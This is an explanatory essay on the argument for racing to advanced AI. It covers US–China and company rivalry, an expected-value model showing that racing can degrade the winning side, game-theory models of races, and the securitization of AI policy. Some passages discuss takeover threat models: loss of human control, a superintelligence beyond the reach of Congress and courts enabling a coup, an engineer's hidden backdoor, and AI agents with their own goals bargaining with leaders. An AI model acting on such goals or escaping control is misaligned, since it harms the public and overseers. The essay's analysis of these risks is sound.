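# How racing to advanced AI changes the side it is meant to help win

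## The argument for racing and what it assumes about the winner

In a race to advanced AI, two or more developers push their systems forward faster than they otherwise would because each fears that another will get there first. The main competitors are the United States and China and, inside each country, the handful of companies that train frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. The American companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the Chinese companies include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot. Companies in the same country also race each other. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers and staff, while both belong to the American effort to stay ahead of China.

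Anyone who favours racing wants a particular state, alliance or company (the preferred side) to reach advanced AI before a competitor (the rival) does. The alternative to racing is restraint, which means slowing or pausing the development of advanced AI, either alone or by agreement with others.

### Why arriving first might matter

Much of the case for racing concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. A nearer milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They think superintelligence could follow soon after AGI, because AI can do AI research. Each system would help build a successor that is better at this research, so progress would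 accelerate. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the process has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

(The word also has an official American use that is easy to confuse with this one. On September 29, 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order that, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". The new name, "Super Intelligence", covers all AI, down to a spam filter.)

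A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating, identify two conditions it would have to meet to provide such an advantage in war. First, the gain in military power would have to be sudden, since a gradual gain would give other states time to catch up with their own projects. Second, superintelligence would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy the attacker's cities has not been overpowered. Rendall and colleagues describe how some analysts imagine AI doing this, either by locating an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by designing an impenetrable missile defence.

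Other analysts doubt it. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods even if a superintelligence used them, and others who expect spies to erase any lead before it becomes decisive. The events of 2026 have strengthened only half of the case. AI that speeds up AI research makes a sudden leap in capability more plausible, but it does not by itself make submarines easier to find.

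### The argument step by step

Advocates differ in emphasis, but most versions of the argument fit the following pattern.

1. Advanced AI is coming. If our side holds back, someone else will build it.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a decisive advantage, or at least the power to set the rules for everyone else.
3. Our side would use that power much better than the rival would.
4. *When our side wins, it will still have the qualities that make it preferable today.*
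5. Racing gives our side a better chance of arriving first than restraint does.
6. So our side should build it first.

The step in italics assumes that the preferred side's character will stay the same. Advocates seldom state this assumption, and its absence is easy to miss, but the argument needs it because it compares the two sides as they are now, while the winner will use its power years from now, after intense competition. The assumption is defensible. Constitutions outlast most technologies, and an advocate can concede that the preferred side will get somewhat worse, so long as the rival remains clearly worse.

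The rest of the argument has well-known critics. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, which weakens the claim that someone else will build it if America waits. Anthropic disagrees, and points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what "leading" means when one country may have the best model and the other the better factories, robots and power supply. People also dispute whether racing improves the odds of victory, which is a separate question from what victory would be worth.

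### Who makes the argument, and what they hope to gain

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument bluntly in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*, one part of which is titled "The Free World Must Prevail". In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he wrote that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Advocates of this kind expected a coalition of democracies to develop superintelligence first and use that advantage to protect liberal democracy from authoritarian states armed with the same technology.

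In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI. The idea was not yet policy. Katzke and Futerman observed at the end of that year that most of Washington wanted a general technological lead over China, which a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence.

The fullest recent statement of the argument for racing is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May that compares two futures. In the first, the United States has tightened its export controls on advanced chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models by harvesting their outputs (known as distillation). American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the United States has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind, cheap, and used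 across much of the world.

In the first future, Anthropic expects that democracies would have time to write the rules for AI, their networks would be harder to attack, and their strength would deter aggression. The United States would also gain leverage to bring China into agreements on AI safety. Anthropic expects medical and economic gains as well from a successful transition to advanced AI. The harm it wants to avoid is unlimited repression. It argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and that powerful AI may free them from that need. It cites the surveillance of Xinjiang as an early case. The reasoning is persuasive, but it applies to countries other than China too. Any government that gets such systems could do without its enforcers, so much depends on what kind of government the winner has.

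Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and prefers to describe an ongoing contest for advantage. This makes the argument easier to defend in one respect, because its proponents only have to show that the leader shapes the rules, not that superintelligence would let its owner overpower the world. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf that the country that leads in AI will shape the global order of this century. But if the contest has no end, the argument must also assume that the preferred side will keep its character for as long as the contest lasts, rather than only until it wins.

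Anthropic accepts that close competition changes how the American side behaves. If Chinese companies catch up, it warns, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Its remedy is a longer lead. Anthropic also argues that the political systems in which people build AI will shape the technology, but it says almost nothing about how competing over the technology might change those systems, including the American one. It lists "resilience", a country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic upheaval, as one of four fronts of the competition, but adds "we won't focus on it in this essay".

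*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of holding its views on China as articles of faith. That seems too harsh for Anthropic's paper as a whole, because the company offers evidence on chips, such as an analysis that puts the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's. The charge fits much better where Anthropic takes for granted that a democracy in the lead will keep behaving like one.

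### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei's September essay is harder to place, because it is mainly a plea to slow down. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. But according to Bauschard's account of the passage on China, Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more than that, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Those projects would then run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid and, if they survived them, could "militarily dominate democracies".

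The American lead may be too short for the slowdown that Amodei thinks worthwhile. He believes that an extra year or two spent on making AI safe could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic estimated in May only that American models were at least several months ahead. Unless the true lead is well above that minimum, the United States could slow down that much and stay ahead only if its lead grew or China slowed down too. So even this case for caution keeps the argument for racing, which limits how much the preferred side may slow down. In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, giving as one reason against a pause that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

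Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that people had opposed American AI bills by arguing that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. He called that argument "absolutely correct".

The current US administration makes a simpler case. In a September 2026 statement quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Being first is itself the prize in this argument, which includes no comparison of political systems and leaves out what the winner does afterwards. Later that month, Trump gathered the heads of the big technology companies at the White House, on terms that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. The leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. Trump also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star reported in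 *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although a summit with Xi Jinping had just made some progress; Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Researchers outside government and industry also make the democratic version of the argument. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

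### A careful company instead of a free country

The same argument is made about companies, with a careful company in place of the democracy and a careless one in place of the autocracy. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic has described its own existence as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have companies focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less. This version also relies on an unstated assumption, that the company will remain careful while it competes at the frontier for customers, investors and staff, though AI companies have dropped safety promises before.

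Amodei says his "Race to the Top" means setting an example that others feel obliged to copy, not hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. On this account, a leading company needs influence rather than a decisive advantage. But Amodei acknowledges a tension, because the method works best for a company at the front, and staying there speeds up the whole field.

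Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he argues that Amodei, as Anthropic's chief executive, is poorly placed to decide how fast everyone should go, because Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei conceded part of this in a January 2026 essay, covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which counted AI companies among the sources of danger.

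The same argument can be made for the other side winning. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his skill at writing low-level code within a year, but he keeps building it because other companies would do so anyway. He wants the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control it. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry read Amodei's September essay as proof that America seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Liu and Amodei agree that the technology is coming and that it matters who holds it, but they disagree about which side to trust.

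### The value premium

That judgement of trust can be expressed as a value premium, which is how much better a future people can expect if the preferred side wins than if its rival does. Because the premium is a difference, it can be large even when the preferred side is unremarkable. An American with a low opinion of the US government may still put a high premium on its beating China, out of fear of what the Chinese government would do. Anthropic's premium rests on both the good that democracies would do with a lead and the repression that a Chinese lead would make possible.

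Rendall and colleagues count war and the loss of human control over AI among the dangers of racing. A supporter of racing accepts these dangers in return for the premium. Someone who expected both sides to use victory in much the same way would have little reason to accept them.

The premium depends on what the winner is like when it wins, but supporters usually estimate it by comparing the two sides as they are today. They see elections, independent courts and a free press on one side, and censorship and one-party rule on the other. By the time the preferred side wins, it will have spent years treating each month of delay as an advantage to the enemy, and it may no longer be the side its supporters preferred.

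## How a change in the winner alters the value of winning

Even if racing makes the preferred side worse, it could still be the right choice if the rival would be worse still. The more racing raises the preferred side's chance of winning, the more decline its supporters can accept.

### The calculation

Call the preferred side A and the rival B. Let p be A's chance of winning, and let V_A and V_B be the value of the future that follows each side's victory. Let c be the chance of catastrophe, meaning a disaster that ruins the outcome whoever is ahead, such as permanent loss of control over AI or a great-power war. Catastrophe counts as 0, and without one, either A or B wins. The expected value of the future is then

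(1 − c) × [p × V_A + (1 − p) × V_B]

and the value premium is V_A − V_B.

The values in the formula depend on whose good counts. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) separates the claim that racing serves a country's own interest from the more demanding moral claim, which requires that country's victory to be much better for the world. The formula works with either standard, as long as the same one is used throughout. An American and a Brazilian could agree about everything that would follow an American victory and still value it differently, because only the American would have a vote.

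Write p₀ for A's chance of winning under restraint and p₁ for its chance if it races. Suppose at first that there is no risk of catastrophe and that racing leaves both sides as restraint would have left them. Racing then changes only the odds, and it gains

(p₁ − p₀) × (V_A − V_B)

This is positive whenever racing improves A's chances and A is the better side. So the argument for racing works if its unstated assumption holds.

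Now let racing lower V_A by an amount d. The baseline for d is what A would have become under restraint, not what A is today, because restraint would change A too. The gain from racing becomes

(p₁ − p₀) × (V_A − V_B) − p₁ × d

The premium is multiplied by the *increase* in A's chances, while the decline is multiplied by the whole of A's chance of winning. Racing adds some victories, but it makes every victory worth less, including those that A would have won anyway. It stops paying once the share of the premium that A loses, d / (V_A − V_B), reaches

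(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a win by A is worth 100 (V_A), a win by B is worth 40 (V_B), and racing raises A's chance of winning from 60% to 75%. The expected value of restraint is 0.60 × 100 + 0.40 × 40 = 76, and the expected value of racing is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 40 = 85. If racing also lowers V_A by 12 points, to 88, the expected value of racing falls to 76, the same as restraint. That 12-point drop is 20% of the original 60-point gap between V_A and V_B.

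Over 100 such contests, racing gives A 15 extra victories, each worth 60 points more than a defeat, for a total gain of 900 points. But each of A's 75 victories is now worth 12 points less, for a total loss of 900.

The tolerable loss varies a great deal with the odds:

| A's chance under restraint | A's chance if it races | Share of the premium A can lose before racing stops paying |
|---|---|---|
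| 10% | 40% | 75% |
| 30% | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% | 20% |
| 80% | 90% | 11% |
| 80% | 85% | 6% |

An underdog can accept a lot of change in itself in order to win, but a favourite can accept very little. This is a problem for anyone who says both that America is comfortably ahead and that it must race. They can reply that restraint would lose the lead, which makes p₀ low, but then their case for racing depends heavily on that prediction. The size of the premium does not affect what share of it a side can accept losing. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory can accept a larger absolute decline than someone who mildly dislikes the idea, but only the same share of the premium.

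Catastrophe risk reduces how much A can decline before racing stops being worthwhile. If racing brings a 5% chance of catastrophe and restraint brings none, racing is worth 80.75 even if A keeps its character, and a decline of about 6.7 points cancels the remaining gain. At a risk of about 10.6%, the gain disappears even without a decline. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15% risk from racing, based on surveys of AI researchers, and none from a project that pauses for maximum safety. In this example, a 15-point increase in risk would make racing worse than restraint even if A kept its character. The actual increase would be smaller if A held back alone, since B might still race and bring the same risk on everyone.

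A decline of 12 points could also be an expected loss, where A usually keeps its character but sometimes loses it completely. If a winner that keeps its character is worth 100 and one that becomes as bad as B is worth 40, a 20-point rise in the chance of the bad outcome lowers the expected value of winning by 0.20 × 60 = 12 points. In this example, a supporter who thinks racing adds a one-in-five chance of A becoming as bad as B should be indifferent between racing and restraint. With the 5% catastrophe risk included, an added chance of one in nine is enough to make them indifferent.

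### When the rival gets worse too

Racing can also harden the rival. Suppose this lowers V_B from 40 to 30, with no added risk of catastrophe. Racing now breaks even with restraint when V_A is about 91.3, because 0.75 × 91.3 + 0.25 × 30 is about 76. The premium is then 61.3, larger than the original 60. If V_A falls to 91, the premium is still 61, but racing is worth slightly less than restraint.

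So the premium can widen while racing becomes a worse idea, depending on why B hardened. If B would have hardened to 30 under restraint as well, the gain from racing grows from 9 points to 10.5. If racing made B harden, the gain shrinks from 9 points to 6.5, even with A unchanged. People who judge the race by comparing the two sides will miss this difference, because each new sign of repression in the rival will seem to strengthen the case for beating it.

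### What the technology would do anyway

The same question of cause arises for the preferred side. Only the race effect belongs in d, meaning the change in A that racing causes beyond what the technology would have caused without a race. If advanced AI would damage A just as much at a slower pace, the damage lowers the value of A's victory under both racing and restraint.

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no single bad actor can do too much damage, and that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would end this balance because whoever controls it can defeat all opposition. In the essay's example, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first ASI, and the head of the project decides to seize power. If the president sent the army, the ASI would defeat it, and if Congress ordered DARPA to hand the system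 over, DARPA could refuse. The essay concludes that the outcome, "by strong default", is a global dictatorship whether a democracy or a totalitarian state builds ASI first, even if the ASI does exactly what its controllers want.

If this is right, the premium is much smaller than supporters of racing think, because it is only the difference in value between two likely dictatorships. That difference could still be worth something, but if the two were equally bad, better odds of winning would be worth nothing. Suppose the technology lowers V_A from 100 to 60 however fast it is developed, while V_B stays at 40. Restraint is then worth 52 and racing 55, so racing is still better, but by 3 points instead of 9. A race effect of only 4 points would now cancel that gain, and so would an added catastrophe risk of about 5.5%.

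The claim does not show that racing is worse than restraint, because restraint that merely delays superintelligence would end in the same dictatorship. It counts against racing only if going more slowly improves the chance of escaping that outcome. The essay describes two ways out, and time matters for both. In one, AI improves gradually, many people have access to each generation, and no new generation can overpower all the copies of the last. In the other, the superintelligence itself protects democracy and refuses orders to violate people's liberties. The essay suggests that laws might bring this about by opening AI training to public audit and requiring developers to instil respect for liberal democracy, but legislators would have to pass them before the system was finished. A race makes both escapes less likely.

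*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* depends heavily on the claim that this outcome is the default, and readers have challenged it. One objects that dozens of serious competitors in several countries are more likely to produce a messy contest than a monopoly. That reader adds that overwhelming military superiority did not let the United States control Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq politically, and that people inside an organisation often leak, defect or sabotage when its leaders grab power illegitimately. Another notes that Oppenheimer did not take over after building the atomic bomb. These are good reasons to doubt that dictatorship is nearly certain, but they are weaker against a system that can do the work of soldiers and officials, since past occupiers and plotters failed largely because they needed people to cooperate.

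Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, are more optimistic still. They observe that warnings about AI locking in one set of values forever often assume a single "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to prevent one from arising, and they see no obvious way for one to emerge if AGI arrives in liberal democracies. They compare today's pessimists to Marx, who correctly identified pressures on wages and concentrations of wealth but did not foresee how democracies would respond.

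Goldstein and Salib's argument is less convincing about revolt. They use a model from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites accept democracy because it makes their promise to share wealth believable to people who might otherwise rebel. AI that made rebellion hopeless would remove the reason for the promise. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology may also give ordinary citizens access to powerful weapons, and that AI agents may have their own goals and bargain with leaders. But a government would not need to bargain with AI that obeyed it, and widespread access to weapons of mass destruction would be a poor basis for a welfare state.

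Goldstein and Salib's view supports racing less than it might seem to. They expect democracies to survive because courts, elections and legislatures will be working when the technology arrives. If so, the technology effect is small and V_A is high, but V_A is high because of those institutions, so racing lowers it if racing damages them.

### From decisive abroad to decisive at home

How much the winner's character matters also depends on what winning brings. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. People who expect the first superintelligence to give its owner dominance over everyone else should care most about V_A and V_B, while those who expect humanity to lose control of it should care most about c. The third camp expects AI to replace much human work without letting any country overpower the others, which would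 make the difference between first and second place much smaller.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman address people who expect dominance by granting the premises of the argument for racing and asking what follows. The premises are that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, know this, and care above all about their survival. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these premises. First, a rival that saw such a weapon coming would have reason to attack before it was finished. Second, losing control of a system stronger than every army would be ruinous, and the rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to work out how to control it. The third danger, which is the one that bears on V_A, is that if a system could defeat foreign militaries, no one at home could restrain the few people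 who controlled it.

In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Katzke and Futerman restated the argument. They argue that Congress could not meaningfully oversee an agency that controlled a superintelligent system, and that courts could not enforce their rulings against it. A corrupt official, a coup or a sophisticated hack might be enough to end American democracy. Amadori and colleagues share the worry and add that an engineer could plant a hidden backdoor.

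A system that can defeat every foreign army can also defeat the American one, but a country can hold a decisive advantage over its rivals without any faction inside it holding one over the rest of the country. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and this did not let the officials in charge of them rule the country. A bomb is useless for collecting taxes or running a court, and many people have to cooperate before anyone can use it. For an advantage abroad to give a small group control at home, that group would have to be able to direct the system without the consent of others, and no other part of the government could have anything comparable. That may well turn out to be true of superintelligence, but it depends on who has access to the system and who can refuse an order, which a decisive advantage over China does not determine.

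The critique also applies only to those who accept its premises. Anthropic can avoid this version of the problem because its case does not rest on a decisive advantage, but it then has to accept that winning would bring smaller benefits.

Most of the argument about power at home concerns the technology rather than the race, since a superintelligence built slowly by a single agency would also put that agency beyond Congress's reach. Katzke and Futerman bring in the race at the end, where they argue that a crash programme would proceed quickly and in secret, without the public debate, legal work and institutional design that might keep the system accountable. This part bears on d, and they assert it more than they demonstrate it.

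### Whether rational rivals would still race

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a state could reason its way into a race. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. So it builds. In the example, an American system that stays under control counts as a good result. But suppose such a system had some chance of destroying American democracy, and the United States considered this as bad as Chinese domination. Building would then be the worse choice if that chance exceeded about 11%, because the 10% chance of losing control plus 11% of the remaining 90% comes to about 20%.

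The danger to democracy would not deter a state that cares only about its survival. The United States, for example, would still exist after a coup, with the coup's leaders making its decisions. The danger gives citizens a reason to prefer restraint, but it gives an ambitious official much less of one. The claim that states themselves will prefer restraint must therefore rest mostly on the risks of war and loss of control.

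Game theory can describe the choice. The table gives one state's payoff in each situation, first as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing see it, then as Katzke and Futerman see it.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of racing, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

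The upper row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other state does. The lower row is a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. (Katzke and Futerman's own payoff table describes a trust dilemma only if the first number in each cell belongs to the column player. Under the usual convention it belongs to the row player, and then holding back would be the better choice whatever the other state did, so there would be no dilemma.)

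The two views differ on whether a state does better by racing alone or when both states hold back, so a change in the winner can turn one game into the other. If racing changes the winner so much that a lone victory is worth less than 3, a state in the upper row no longer has a reason to race against a rival that holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the ranking of their numbers matters. Cooperation looks easy with Katzke and Futerman's numbers, because a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, but that result comes from valuing a lone race at 2 and mutual restraint at 10.

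Roussel and colleagues find that a trust dilemma is only one of four possibilities. Both states may prefer to pause whatever the other does, both may prefer to race, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it. Which of these holds depends partly on the winner's advantage, W. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. With the settings they use for well-informed rivals, their formula makes a mutual pause between two evenly matched states stable when losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At W = 0.7 the threshold drops to about 0.8, so a mutual pause is easier to sustain when winning matters less.

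Their model builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where the corresponding quantity is "enmity", e. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a competitor's success at 1 − e. Enmity is therefore the premium divided by V_A, or 0.6 in the worked example.

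When no team knows how capable anyone is, a team that cuts its safety, s, by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. With enmity e, winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the contests the team would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total when there are n teams. The two effects balance at s = μ / (e × n), or at full safety if this formula gives more than 1. With two teams and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75% when enmity is 1, 58% when it is 0.6, and zero when it is 0.25 or less. Armstrong and colleagues found that lower enmity also reduced the danger when teams knew their own capability and when they knew everyone's.

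A race that makes the two sides more alike may become less intense, because each side has less to fear from the other's victory. But enmity also falls when the better side gets worse. It drops from 0.60 to about 0.55 if V_A declines from 100 to 88, or if V_B improves from 40 to about 45. The model counts both changes as improvements because it always values a team's own success at 1.

The race may never calm down, even if the rivals grow more alike. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same fixed level of enmity, so competition cannot change it in their model. But real governments and companies act on the enmity they feel, and years of rivalry can make them more afraid of each other while their differences shrink. Their leaders would then take greater risks to win, although winning would be worth less.

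## How AI becomes a matter of national survival

American companies and officials have used the race with China to argue for both tighter and looser limits on chip exports, for larger military budgets, for weaker privacy rules and for a ban on state AI laws. They can use it to justify such different policies because they present AI as a question of national survival. Scholars of international relations call this securitization: a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal rules that it would otherwise dispute.

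### From a warning to an emergency

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They place public issues on a scale. Issues at one end never concern the state. Those in the middle are political, which means that governments legislate, spend and argue about them in the usual way. Those at the far end are security issues, on which leaders claim the right to bypass normal political procedures. An issue becomes a security issue in four steps.

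1. A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that something people value, such as the state or the nation, may not survive.
2. The speaker says that time is short. After some point of no return it will be too late, but there is a way out for those who act now.
3. An audience accepts or refuses the claim. Who counts as the audience depends on whose consent the speaker needs, which could be that of voters, a legislature or a few generals.
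4. If the audience accepts, the speaker can break rules that would otherwise apply, for example by keeping decisions secret or acting without the legislature's approval.

If the audience rejects the claim, the speaker has made only what Buzan and colleagues call a "securitizing move". By their definition, the move succeeds when the claim wins enough support that the audience would tolerate an emergency measure, even if leaders never take one.

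Securitized threats can be real. Britain treated a German invasion as a matter of survival in 1940, and was right to. So even if American leaders have securitized AI, the danger from China may still be real. Buzan and colleagues nevertheless consider securitization a drawback, because it cuts argument short and leaves decisions to fewer people. It lowers the value premium even when the threat is real, since open argument and shared decisions are part of what makes a democracy the preferred side.

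An issue returns to ordinary politics when leaders stop describing it as a matter of survival, or when courts and legislatures take it back and treat it as one problem among many. Scholars call this desecuritization. The end of a war is an obvious occasion for it, but the contest Anthropic describes has no end point, so it would not provide such an occasion.

The argument for racing closely matches the first two steps. The point of no return is superintelligence, because whoever has it first might stay ahead for good, and the way out is to win. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews academic and policy writing that compares the rivalry to the Cold War, and concludes that the securitization of AI largely shapes the comparison.

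### Who told the story of a race

Talk of competition over AI is older than the current race. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorted news articles about AI into four frames, including "Competition" and "Killer Robots". It suggests that a hardening of foreign-policy discussion between 2012 and 2015 may have led general audiences to see AI as a contest between countries. In 2015 the "Killer Robots" frame was still almost as common as "Competition", but it later became the rarest of the four.

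The story of an AI race took its present shape in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In early 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They worried that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely.

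Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject with three co-authors in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), which traces how technology companies have used the story. One co-author also presents much of the material in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The evidence consists of congressional testimony, newspaper advertisements, submissions to government, political donations, and the movement of people between companies, think tanks and the White House.

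| Year | Who invoked China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to intelligence officials | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Fewer restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission under Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | Five times the Pentagon's AI spending, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
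| 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | A trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy |
| 2024 | A campaign that the investors Andreessen Horowitz paid for | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests |
| 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | Faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules |

Altman told the officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One of them later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner went on to start a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

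Anthropic and Nvidia both accept that the United States must beat China, but they disagree about chip exports, so the threat alone does not determine the policy. Anthropic wants tighter controls so that China cannot catch up. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each favours the policy that suits its business, which is a reason to examine their remedies separately from the threat, though not to dismiss either. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe what they say.

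Companies used the argument against competition law before superintelligence was a widespread concern. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recounts that a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 hearing, which said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 twelve former defence and intelligence officials signed a letter warning that new antitrust bills threatened national security. Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded or were linked to. President Biden's administration rejected the reasoning in a July 2021 order, which declared that domestic monopolies were no answer to foreign ones. China was also enforcing antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent, although the argument assumed that its largest companies were safe from such action.

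Fears about AI safety also contributed to the view that AI is a matter of national survival. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI turned into concern that China, an authoritarian state, might reach AGI first. Researchers who had worked on catastrophic risks helped shape the sweeping export controls on advanced chips that the United States imposed in October 2022.

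This record is good evidence of who used the argument and what they wanted, but weaker evidence that the argument changed what government did. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but AI improved so much in those years that the request would probably have grown even without competition from China. Transformer also has a stake in the history. It discloses that its main funder paid for work at CSET and RAND, two of the research organisations it says influenced Biden's officials.

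### The attempt to override state AI laws

"Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer. But the Senate was a large exception in 2025.

In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) records supporters' warning that without the ban, the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. The chief executive of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, also said that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead".

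The ban went further than ordinary deregulation but fell short of an emergency measure. The Constitution allows Congress to override state laws, but Congress usually replaces them with federal rules, and in this case it had almost none to offer. Supporters also put the ban in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, to avoid the 60 votes that most contested laws need.

The House passed the bill in May, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* attributes the result to objections from both parties and from Republican governors, who raised child safety and states' rights. A senator could badly want to beat China and still refuse to leave children without the protection of state laws for a decade. In the theory's terms, this was a securitizing move that failed because the audience did not accept that the threat outweighed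 everything else.

The administration then turned to methods that did not require the Senate's consent. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that described the country as in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order like this cannot cancel a state law, but the threat of lawsuits and lost grants may be enough to make a state reconsider.

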